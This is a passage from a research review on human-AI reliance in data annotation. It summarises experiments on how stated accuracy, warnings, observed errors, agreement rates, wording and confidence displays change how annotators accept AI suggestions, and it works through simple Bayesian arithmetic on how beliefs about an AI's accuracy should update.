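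In the first half, people who read that the model was right 90% or 95% of the time switched to its answer more often than people who read 60%, 70% or no figure. Switch rates differed little within each of these two groups. In their summary of the results, He and colleagues put the switch rate at about 30% for people who read no figure, and final agreement with the model at about 75% for those people and only about 80% for those who read 90% or 95%. Someone who believes a model is right 95% of the time should overrule it only when they are more than 95% sure of their own answer, which can't happen often when the question is whether two strangers will want to meet again. So people either did not fully believe the figure or were far too sure of their own answers.

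Stated accuracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in workers' switch rates. Half of the workers earned an extra 10 cents for every correct answer, but their response to stated accuracy did not detectably differ from that of workers who earned a flat fee.

At the halfway point, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases. After that, stated accuracy accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in switching. The remaining difference was mainly between people who had read a stated accuracy of 60% and people who had read 90% or 95%.

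The other two experiments varied how well the model had done in the first half. In the second, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. When the model had been right every time, people who had read 90% still switched more often than people who had read 60%. When it had been right only 55% of the time, there was no significant difference between them (p = 0.515). In the third, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and it still affected switching even after an observed accuracy of 55%. Observed accuracy affected switching whichever figure people had read. Seeing a model perform poorly therefore reduces the effect of a high stated accuracy but may not eliminate it.

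In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people seem to have compared the model's record with their own score rather than with its stated accuracy. They agreed with the model more after the halfway report, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and had just learned that it had been right only 80% of the time. If they had been comparing its record with its stated accuracy, they should have trusted it less. But most had done worse than the model, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that had been right only 55% of the time. People did not start following it more, even if they had done worse themselves. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

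Perhaps people underuse a stated accuracy figure because they don't have a feel for what it means. In their loan experiment, He and colleagues tried to fix this with analogies. One group of participants saw only the AI's suggestions. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure and was told that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, French trains at running on time, or the AstraZeneca vaccine at protecting against covid.

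Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Final accuracy was 54% with suggestions alone and 55% with the figure, but 48% with an analogy. People who knew the subject of an analogy well did find it more useful, rating it 4.0 out of 5 on average, against 2.1 among those who didn't know the subject at all. They also rated the AI as easier to understand and predict. In a second study, 248 people each saw all three analogies. They knew far more about weather forecasts and the vaccine than about French trains, but they relied on the AI equally with all three.

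The plain figure's lack of effect is consistent with the results of Yin and colleagues, since 75% is close to the 70% that made no difference in their first experiment. It is less clear why accuracy fell with analogies. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the AI could be wrong, which made relying on it feel riskier than relying on themselves. One participant, who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong, reported thinking the same of the AI. But if the analogies had made people less willing to rely on the AI, people should have switched less often, and the researchers detected no such drop.

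He and colleagues suggest more broadly that participants understood the accuracy figure well enough but overestimated themselves. That would fit the overconfident fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues, and it would also explain why a clearer number didn't help, since participants weren't wrong about the AI. But He and colleagues didn't measure how confident people were in their own answers, so this remains a plausible guess. A project that announces an AI's accuracy could test it with little extra effort by also telling annotators how accurate people usually are without help.

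### Telling people to be wary

If favourable attitudes lead annotators to miss errors, a project might tell them to be sceptical. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such an instruction with 131 people in four experiments. Some people sorted coloured shapes into two types, following rules they had to work out from examples. Others decided whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task ran once in a laboratory and once online.

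Participants first labelled 216 images alone. One to ten days later they labelled images again, with suggestions that the researchers had simulated but presented as an AI's. In the first and last thirds of this session, each suggestion had a 90% chance of being right. In the middle third the chance fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%. All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. One group also read that its errors might be obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

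The warning barely changed how often people switched to a suggestion that differed from their first-session answer. People who had read the warning switched to wrong suggestions 34.3% of the time, against 34.8% for the others, and to right suggestions 74.4% of the time, against 74.1%. A more detailed analysis measured how much each person's ability to tell the two categories apart had improved since the first session. By that measure, the warned group gained slightly less from right suggestions, and any protection against wrong ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit that the researchers had expected.

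According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on AI did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance, but did make them ignore more of the correct recommendations.

The experiment by Peters and Scharlau is better evidence about warnings than about distrust. Participants rated their trust and distrust of the AI every two blocks, and the warned group's ratings did not detectably differ from the other group's, so the warning seems not to have made people more distrustful. Participants who reported more trust switched more often (a correlation of 0.43), gained more from right suggestions and lost more from wrong ones. But they gave these ratings during the task, after they had seen dozens of suggestions and formed their own opinions of them.

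## What annotators learn about the AI while they work

Annotators start work with some belief about the AI, and every suggestion gives them a chance to revise it. How far a few errors should change the belief depends on how firm it is, which is easiest to express as a number of past cases. An annotator whose belief of 85% accuracy is worth ten cases is in the same position as someone who has already seen 8.5 right suggestions and 1.5 wrong ones. New suggestions add to the count:

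belief = (past right + new right) / (past cases + new cases)

If an annotator expects 85% of the AI's suggestions to be right and gives that belief the weight of 10 observed cases, three wrong suggestions in a row lower the estimate to 8.5/13, or about 65%. If the belief has the weight of 100 cases, the estimate falls only to 85/103, or about 83%. This standard statistical rule for learning an unknown rate assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same and that every suggestion is equally informative.

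People don't seem to hold firmly to an AI's stated accuracy once they see how it performs. Yin and colleagues found that a model's record over just 20 cases affected how often workers switched to its answer, whatever accuracy figure they had read. A few cases should presumably be enough to change a vague impression of AI, but it should take many to change a belief based on a test of thousands of items.

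An annotator also has to notice an error for it to lower their belief about the AI, and a missed error counts as a success. An annotator with the ten-case belief who misses all three errors ends up at 11.5/13, or 88%, and thinks better of the AI than before. An annotator who catches one of them ends up at 81%, only slightly below the starting belief.

### Early errors, experts and novices

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether errors damage trust more when they come early. In the online study, 111 people reviewed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the label. An entomologist on the team had prepared both by hand to simulate an AI, making 19 of the labels right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw the wrong ones first.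 About half of the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology or worked in the field, while the rest were mostly computing students who knew little or nothing about insects.

Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The order of the right and wrong labels made no detectable difference to the novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy at the end. Experts who saw the right labels first reported much more trust on average than those who saw the errors first, whose trust was low throughout. The first group's trust fell as they saw errors.

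Much of this is what the updating rule predicts for someone with no bias. An expert who notices every error and starts with the ten-case belief of 85% should end at 27.5/50, or 55%, after all 40 photographs, in either order. But the order should matter a great deal along the way. Averaged over the eight points at which participants gave ratings, the belief would be 79% with the right labels first and 43% with the wrong ones first. The rule also explains why trust changed so little in the second group. By the first rating, those experts had already seen five errors, which should have lowered their belief to 57%, close to the 55% at which it should have ended.

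The better evidence that first impressions last comes from the end of the study, when all the experts had seen the same labels. Those who had seen the correct labels first still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy. Of the 27 experts who began with errors, only 8 wrote that their trust had risen, and 11 wrote that they didn't trust the system at all. One of the 27 noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. However, the order of the labels did not quite have a significant effect on a longer trust questionnaire (p = 0.055).

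In the emissions task, three wrong suggestions at the start did not detectably change how annotators treated the rest. This conflicts with the insect study less than it seems to. Beck and colleagues' annotators came from a general crowdworking platform, so they were more like the insect study's novices than its entomologists, and many missed errors that required knowledge of the accounting rules. They also saw only three bad suggestions, compared with 21 in the insect study. Even if they noticed all three and lowered their estimate of the AI's accuracy to 65%, their decisions might not have changed, because someone who finds that a figure doesn't match the table will reject it whether they think the AI is 65% or 88% accurate.

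The insect study measured trust and estimates of accuracy, but participants didn't produce their own labels, so it doesn't show whether the disappointed experts would have rejected more good suggestions. Its results still give projects with expert annotators more reason than projects with crowdworkers to worry about a bad first batch. Nourani and colleagues propose showing experts a mix of right and wrong outputs at the beginning, so that the first outputs they see aren't unrepresentative by chance, but they didn't test this.

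### Which errors count most

The updating rule gives every error the same weight, which would be a poor way to judge a person. Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled at labelling photographs. Skilled colleagues mislabel 2% of the clear photographs and 50% of the badly blurred ones, while unskilled colleagues mislabel 20% and 80%. If the new colleague mislabels a clear photograph, the chance that the colleague is skilled falls from 50% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. Mislabelling a blurred one lowers it only to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.80), or 38%. Whether an annotator should judge an AI the same way depends on whether the AI has trouble with the same photographs as people.

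In a 2026 experiment with 577 American adults, Anthis and colleagues tested whether people react more strongly to an AI's errors on easy tasks than on hard ones. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and guessed each time whether it would succeed. The researchers made it fail one, three or five times, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's record and bid for chances to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

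More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. With a 50-cent reward, the 6-cent drop corresponds to a 12-point drop in the believed chance that the tool would succeed, although its success rate had differed by 40 points. Under the updating rule, people would respond this weakly if their earlier belief carried as much weight as about 23 cases, since 4/(23 + 10) is 0.12. The estimate of 23 is rough because the bids also reflected participants' doubts about their own instructions to the tool.

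Bids didn't differ significantly between people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams and those who saw it fail on hard ones, averaging 23 and 25 cents respectively (p = 0.161). But the experiment can't rule out a difference of about 3 cents, which is how much two additional errors lowered bids. The comparison also averaged bids over easy and hard diagrams, so it could have missed people learning to avoid the tool for simple diagrams and use it for complex ones.

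Other parts of the data showed some signs that participants reacted to easy errors. Their general expectations of what AI could do for them fell slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers found this last pattern while exploring the data, so it needs to be tested separately.

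*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) reports a clearer result from a labelling task. Participants saw 30 sentences from descriptions of products that shoppers wanted to buy, each labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether the label was right. Some sentences were easy, such as one about pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were impossible to judge, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The gold labels were certain even for these, because the researchers knew which product each writer had been asked to describe.

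The researchers wrote the labels themselves and did not tell participants who had written them. Three groups of 45 people each saw 30 labels, 8 of them wrong, so the real accuracy was always 73%. Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the errors fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones, and 78% when they fell on impossible ones.

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious errors come to mind more easily when people look back. But participants' answers during the task suggest a simpler explanation, which is that they missed many of the other errors:

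| Where the 8 errors fell | Labels participants accepted | Accuracy they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

People who saw easy errors thought the labels were right about as often as they had accepted them. If easy errors had carried extra weight in memory, their estimate should have been well below 64%. In the other two groups, the estimates were lower than the acceptance rates, perhaps because people accepted some labels without being convinced. Several wrote that they had said yes when in doubt. Even when 8 of the 10 impossible sentences had wrong labels, participants accepted 67% of the labels on them.

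Doubt can also lower annotators' estimate of an AI's accuracy when the AI makes no mistakes. Two further groups saw only correct labels, and estimated the accuracy at 95% when every sentence was easy but 82% when the set included difficult and impossible ones. An AI may therefore look worse only because a project has moved on to harder data.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people give more weight to errors on easy problems, even when they are told the result and so can't miss it. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%. ChatGPT was not detectably more likely to fail the problems that more people failed. This finding covers only an old model and one set of problems, but it made the
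problems a useful test, because anyone who judged ChatGPT by how hard people find each problem would be wrong.

Participants estimated how likely ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person was to solve a problem, learned whether ChatGPT or that person had solved a different one, and then estimated again. The 911 people who judged ChatGPT expected it to do worse on problems that were hard for humans, though the relationship was only about half as strong as among the 222 who judged a person. They also lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. In effect, they judged ChatGPT as they would a new colleague, using what humans find hard to predict what it would get wrong.

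More experience did not always correct this. In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better on the "blue" problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was much better on the "green" ones (66% against 23%). At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was the AI for green and humans for blue. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants made that choice and 34% gave the AI both kinds. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box, 73% made the best choice and 15% gave the AI both kinds.

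These people seem to have concluded from the AI's success on hard problems that it must be better at easy ones too. An annotator who made the same mistake would accept "bear" for a clear picture of a dog because the AI had done well on the blurred pictures. Judging an AI by what humans find difficult can therefore lead annotators to accept too many of its suggestions as well as too few.

The researchers also ran a field experiment with parents and a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers they showed were equally useless, but some misunderstood the question in a way a person might. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy could discuss where to install the seat, which is a reasonable mistake, or recommend baby food, which is a stranger one. Parents' belief in the chatbot fell 80% further after the stranger kind of mistake than after the reasonable kind. After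 the stranger kind, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the reasonable kind.

One reason easy errors hardly affected the bids for diagrams may be that participants saw a summary of the tool's overall record just before they bid. The parents had no such figure and had to guess from a few failures how good the chatbot was. Annotators are usually closer to the parents' position, and may well conclude too much from an absurd label. However, Dreyfuss and Raux did not study people who already had their own answer to compare with the AI's, and that comparison is often the only evidence an annotator has.

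### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When nobody tells annotators who was right, they can still notice how often the AI agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people treat frequent agreement as a sign of competence. They used the speed-dating task from Yin and colleagues' experiments, but set the model's predictions themselves.

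In the first experiment, 301 workers began with 20 cases that most people in a pilot study had answered the same way and with confidence. The model gave that popular answer on 40%, 70% or all of the cases, depending on the worker's group. Because confident people were often wrong, the researchers could choose cases so that the model was right 70% of the time in every group. All three groups then did ten harder cases and saw identical predictions on them.

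Workers thought the model was more accurate and competent if they had seen it agree with them more often. They also switched to its answer more often on the harder cases, whether it was right or wrong, with a medium-sized difference between the highest and lowest agreement groups (d = 0.49, p = 0.004). The researchers assigned the level of agreement at random and kept the model's accuracy fixed, so this is good evidence that something workers learned during the task changed both their beliefs and their compliance. The most natural explanation is that the belief caused the switching, but the result doesn't prove it.

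In the second experiment, 466 workers learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those who saw the higher figure switched more often, but how often workers had agreed with the model earlier no longer had a significant effect on switching overall. Among those who saw 80%, workers who had often agreed with the model still rated it as more competent but, if anything, followed it slightly less.

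Lu and Yin suggest that these workers had learned something about themselves. With two possible answers, the arithmetic supports this. If a model is right 80% of the time and someone agrees with it on half the cases, that person is right between 30% and 70% of the time. Someone who agrees with it on 80% of the cases is right at least 60% of the time and may always be right. Workers who had mostly disagreed with a good model therefore had more reason to defer to it, whatever they thought of its competence in absolute terms.

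The third experiment also suggests that workers compare the AI's accuracy with their own. The researchers kept the amount of agreement roughly constant and varied whether workers felt confident on the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on confident cases reduced switching among workers who had also felt confident when they agreed with the model, but it made no significant difference among workers who had agreed with it mainly on cases they were unsure about. Those workers tended to rate the model's accuracy lower, but they also rated their own lower. The pattern in switching matched the gap between the two ratings more closely than it matched either rating alone. This result is less secure than the others, because the researchers had to drop about a quarter of the 402 workers to make the levels of agreement comparable.

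### Why weaker annotators underrate the AI

Agreement would be a fair guide to an AI's accuracy if the annotator were always right. For everyone else it is too low, and the less accurate the annotator, the worse it gets. Suppose there are 16 labels, the AI is right with probability k, the annotator is right with probability h, their errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the 15 wrong labels. They agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

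agreement = k × h + (1 − k)(1 − h)/15

An AI that is 85% accurate agrees with a 95%-accurate annotator on about 81% of items, but with a 60%-accurate annotator on only about 51%. If both annotators take agreement as a measure of the AI's accuracy, the better one underestimates it by about 4 points and the weaker one by about 34.

The weaker annotator needs the AI more. Someone who is right 60% of the time, and always 60% sure, could raise their accuracy from 60% to 85% by accepting every suggestion. But if they think the AI is only 51% accurate, they will accept none. The stronger annotator loses nothing by rejecting every suggestion.

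Annotators who know their own accuracy can correct for this by solving the equation for k. With h at 0.60 and agreement at 51.4%, they would recover the AI's true accuracy of 85%. If they are really 60% accurate but think they are 80% accurate, the same calculation gives 64%. Annotators who overestimate themselves therefore underestimate the AI, even if they have watched it carefully and reasoned correctly. This complicates the choice between telling annotators how good the AI is and telling them how good they are, because telling them how good they are may correct both beliefs.

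Judging the AI only on items where one feels certain is a sensible shortcut, and Lu and Yin's workers may have been using it. If an annotator's confident answers are right 98% of the time, the rate at which the AI agrees with them will be close to its accuracy on those items. But confidence can be misplaced, as it was for the fact-checkers who called many true statements certainly false. The AI may also do better or worse on those items than on the doubtful ones, where the annotator needs help.

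Shared mistakes produce the opposite error. If the annotator and the AI both confuse the same two animals, they will agree more often than the formula predicts, and the AI will seem better than it is. An AI whose weaknesses differ from the annotator's will seem worse than it is, although its suggestions are more useful. Steyvers and colleagues' collection of blurred photographs included some that the networks nearly always got right and people nearly always got wrong. An annotator without feedback would mistake those correct answers for a run of errors.

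How much annotators learn about the AI from agreeing with it also depends on the number of labels. With two labels, a person who is guessing agrees with any AI half the time, whether it is perfect or useless, and so learns nothing from agreement. Even a weak annotator learns something when there are 16 labels, because two careless guesses rarely match.

### When annotators accept first

All of this assumes that annotators form their own answer before they see the AI's. Under pre-annotation they may not, and then the agreement they remember includes the suggestions they gave way to. Take the 60%-accurate annotator again, and suppose that he or she gives way in 80% of the cases that would otherwise have been disagreements. With an AI that is 85% accurate, final agreement is

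0.514 + 0.486 × 0.80 = 0.90

With an AI that is only 50% accurate, the two would independently agree on about 31% of items, and final agreement is

0.313 + 0.687 × 0.80 = 0.86

The first AI is 35 points more accurate than the second, but the annotator's rate of agreement with it is only 4 points higher. If the annotator always accepts the AI's label, both agreement rates are 100% and carry no information about the AI.

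If an annotator forgets this, each doubtful label they accept can strengthen their impression that the AI is usually right, which makes the next one easier to accept. This could begin as it did in the jacket and laptop study, where people accepted wrong labels when in doubt and thought well of the labels afterwards. The study was too short to show whether that opinion then led them to accept more labels.

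Tse (2024), in *An Investigation of Human Annotators' AI Teammate Selection and Compliance Behaviours*, let annotators choose which of several AI agents would give them suggestions. Participants considered both each agent's recent accuracy and its overall accuracy, which is consistent with the updating rule for an agent whose skill might be changing. Their choices also depended on their own record of complying with suggestions. If an annotator counts frequent compliance in an agent's favour, the reasoning is circular, because it treats the annotator's earlier acceptance as evidence of the agent's skill.

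Participants' compliance depended partly on whether a suggestion matched one of the answers they favoured, and partly on whether it offered a perspective they hadn't considered. The first reason fits the idea that annotators treat agreement as a sign of competence, but the second suggests that they can also accept a suggestion because it differs from their own view, at least if they can see the point of it.

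Most of Tse's participants made up stories, with little evidence, to explain why the agents behaved differently. Differences that prompt such stories can easily arise by chance. If two agents are both 85% accurate and each labels ten items, there is about a one-in-three chance that one will get at least two more right than the other. An annotator could easily decide that the higher-scoring agent is careful and the other has trouble with animals. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that people tell these stories than of how much the stories affect their labels.

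### A weak assistant and a stronger one

If annotators can tell good AI from bad without feedback, they should accept more suggestions from the better one. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) tested this on real annotation work in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. They hired 54 experienced Mechanical Turk workers to sort 79 customer enquiries to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" or "Return Device". Some worked without AI help. The others saw the five labels that a small machine-learning model rated most likely, with bars showing its confidence, and could open the full list.

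The weak version of the model was trained on 21 labelled examples, and its top label was right 44% of the time. The strong version was trained on 221 examples and was right 59% of the time. Workers got feedback while practising on 21 other enquiries, but not during the main task.

| | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Top label right | 44% | 59% |
| Workers chose the top label | 45% | 64% |
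| Workers chose it when it was wrong | 11% | 26% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 78% |

Workers followed the better assistant more often and opened the full list less often with it, on 17% of enquiries compared with 29%. Most of the extra following happened because the better assistant was right more often. From the figures in the table, workers chose the top label in about 88% of the cases where the weak assistant was right and 90% where the strong one was. The larger change was in how often they accepted its mistakes, which may be why 15 extra points of accuracy in the assistant did not improve the final labels. Workers without help were 72% accurate.

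Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak assistant made people wary because it was often confident and wrong, while the strong one showed more moderate confidence and people trusted it more. That is plausible, but a better model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Workers are more likely to miss a mix-up between two kinds of enquiry about roaming charges than a complaint about dropped calls labelled as a request to return a phone. They could then have accepted more of the strong assistant's errors without thinking any better of it.

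The survey afterwards doesn't show whether workers had learned that one assistant was more accurate than the other. Their ratings of accuracy and helpfulness did not differ significantly between the two, but with only 35 people in the assisted groups, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Four in five assisted workers agreed that the suggestions were accurate, although the top label was wrong about half the time. They may have been judging the whole list of five labels, which contained the right one for 86% of enquiries with the weak assistant and 94% with the strong one. Asking how often the top label had been right would have shown whether they had learned the difference.

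## How an AI's wording and explanations change how competent it seems

An LLM labeling a photograph can answer "bear", say "I'm certain it's a bear", or write a paragraph about the shape of the ears. Annotators who can't tell from the photograph whether the label is right may judge it by the wording instead. Judging people's answers this way is often reasonable, because people tend to speak more firmly when they know an answer than when they guess.

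How much the wording should count depends on whether it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and "I'm certain" accompanies 60% of its right labels but only 30% of its wrong ones. A label with that phrase is then right with probability

(0.85 × 0.60) / (0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.30) = 0.92

If an AI uses the phrase with 60% of its correct suggestions and 60% of its incorrect ones, the phrase is uninformative, and the probability that a suggestion is correct stays at 0.85. An annotator who gets no feedback can't easily find out whether an AI uses the phrase this way.

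### Judging an answer by how it is written

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from the wording of an LLM's answer whether it is right. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers in each set were right.

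People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the wording left out much of the available information about which answers were right.

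In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People rated answers as more likely to be right when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then considered only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. People's estimates were better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions, so knowing that a label is doubtful does little to help annotators who don't have a better one.

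Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect in annotation itself. Crowdworkers checked LLM-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for errors such as false statements. The researchers had instructed the models to write some texts authoritatively and others cautiously, but did not show the crowdworkers these instructions. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found that crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

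Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators look for shortcuts and that checking facts takes more effort than noticing tone. Their own count is an imperfect standard because they had a hypothesis to test. The crowdworkers also labelled an AI's text rather than deciding whether to accept its label, but an annotator who reads an LLM's reasons for a label has to do much the same checking.

### A trivia game with hidden answers

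To isolate the effect of wording, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) hid the AI agent's answers from participants. They saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the agent or say they would look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got no points for looking it up. If the gains and losses are equal, relying on the agent gains points on average whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. Participants knew that their score didn't affect their pay.

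The researchers ran three experiments in the first half of 2024, each with 50 new participants from the United States. They assembled the agents' replies from phrases that nine public LLMs, including GPT-4, had often produced. The phrases expressed high ("I'm certain it's..."), moderate ("I believe it's...") or low certainty ("I think it might be..."). At the end, participants rated each agent's warmth, competence and humanlikeness from 1 to 5.

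In the first experiment, participants played with two agents that used the same phrases, but one of them began half of its replies, chosen at random, with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Greetings raised the agent's perceived warmth by 33% on average, its perceived competence by 8% and its humanlikeness by 5%, but raised reliance by only 1.68%. "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" raised perceived competence the most, by 15%. "I'm happy to help!" raised it by half as much but raised reliance slightly more (2.9% against 2.5%).

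The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. The researchers grouped participants by how their ratings of the two agents differed, then compared reliance between the groups. They didn't randomly assign those perceptions, so the 30% is a correlation. Participants who thought the greeting agent was more competent may have relied on it more for that reason, but they rated the agents after playing, so their reliance may instead have shaped their ratings. Adding a greeting, which the researchers did control, had an effect about one-eighteenth as large.

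Perceived competence explained 33% of the variance in reliance between participants, while warmth explained 7% and humanlikeness 6%. These shares overlap, because all three ratings together, along with a variable identifying the participant, explained only 34%, leaving about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Warmth and humanlikeness therefore add almost nothing once competence is taken into account. This fits the distinction between warmth and competence, since a friendly agent may not give useful answers.

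The second experiment varied how certain an agent usually sounded. Participants answered the same 30 geography questions with two agents. Both agents used 20 phrases of moderate certainty, but one also used 10 of high certainty and the other used 10 of low certainty.

| | Usually confident agent | Usually unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on high-certainty phrases | 95.2% | – |
| Reliance on moderate-certainty phrases | 52.4% | 57.4% |
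| Reliance on low-certainty phrases | – | 9.6% |
| Reliance on all replies | 67% | 41% |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Willing to work with it again | 74% | 39.8% |

The overall reliance rates result from the mix of phrases. The rates for moderate certainty are 49% and 54% in the paper's text and differ in its results table, but the gap is five points in both.

Participants thought the unsure agent was less competent and relied on it less overall, but they relied on its moderate phrases more than on the same phrases from the confident agent. This can be reasonable. Suppose two equally good agents answer three equal-sized groups of questions and get 95%, 70% and 40% of them right. The confident agent says "I'm certain" for the first group and "I'm pretty sure" for the other two, so its "pretty sure" answers are right 55% of the time. The unsure agent says "I'm pretty sure"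 for the first two groups, so its "pretty sure" answers are right 82.5% of the time. A listener who accounts for how each agent uses the phrase should therefore trust it more from the unsure agent. Participants' lower opinion of that agent would reduce this effect, which may be why the gap was only five points.

In the third experiment, when the agent used moderate-certainty phrases, participants relied on it for 58.5% of college mathematics questions and 59.8% of abstract algebra questions, but for 52.7% of philosophy questions, 51.0% of world religion questions and 49.6% of law questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of machines as good at calculating. Participants may also have thought that any adviser is more likely to be right about mathematics, where answers are less open to dispute.

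The trivia game differs from annotation in that it hid the answers, which makes wording matter more than it usually would. An annotator sees both the item and the suggested label, and rejects a suggestion by choosing another label. The game also let people compare several agents in one sitting, which makes differences in manner more noticeable. The results are most relevant to labels that the annotator can't check, such as "bear" for a photograph that is nearly all noise. The second experiment also gives projects a reason to be careful when they replace a model. If the new model uses "probably" more sparingly, annotators who learned what the word meant from the old model may misjudge the new one's suggestions.

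### Telling people where the AI is weak

Wording helps an annotator most if it shows which suggestions are worth accepting. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a figure for each case. They asked 272 Americans to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants practised on 10 cases and then did 40 for a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. The suggestions came from a random forest, an older kind of machine-learning model, and were right on 32 of the 40.

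One group worked without the AI, and a second saw only its suggestions. A third also read that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw its confidence in each suggestion. The fifth saw its accuracy on similar people, for example 82.5%, beside the overall 80%. The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second model to predict when the first would be wrong.

They also chose the eight wrong suggestions so that the confidence or accuracy shown was useful on four (below 80%) and misleading on the other four (above 80%, so the AI was overconfident). The table shows the odds of giving the same answer as the AI, relative to people who saw only its suggestions, converted from the study's estimates. An asterisk marks odds that differ significantly from 1.

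| | Told overall accuracy | Shown confidence | Shown accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.32* | 2.06* | 2.23* |
| AI wrong, all eight cases | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| AI wrong, figure too high | 1.31 | 2.79* | 1.88* |
| AI wrong, figure suitably low | 1.38 | 0.61* | 0.55* |

Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so what Behzad and colleagues call compliance is really agreement. The overall accuracy figure seems to have raised agreement about equally whether the AI was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong suggestions could be chance. The case-by-case figures made people agree more with correct suggestions and less with wrong suggestions that had a low figure, but also more with wrong suggestions that had a high figure.

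On balance, the figures helped. People who saw the AI's confidence were right on 82.5% of cases, and those who saw its accuracy on similar people were right on 81.5%. Both groups did significantly better than people with no AI, who were right on 78.0%. People who saw only the AI's suggestions were right on 79.0%. The overall result would be worse with an AI that was more often overconfident. The researchers think the figure for similar people guided trust slightly better than confidence did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI was wrong.

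These groups did not differ significantly in their opinions of the AI, including how well they thought it understood the link between the data and income. They seem to have become choosier about its suggestions without changing their view of its skill. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, by contrast, displaying the AI's confidence changed workers' beliefs about it but hardly changed how often they switched answers. Each worker in that experiment saw confidence scores that were either all high or all low, whereas the scores in the income study varied from case to case and so helped people decide which suggestions to doubt.

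### Explanations that make no sense to people

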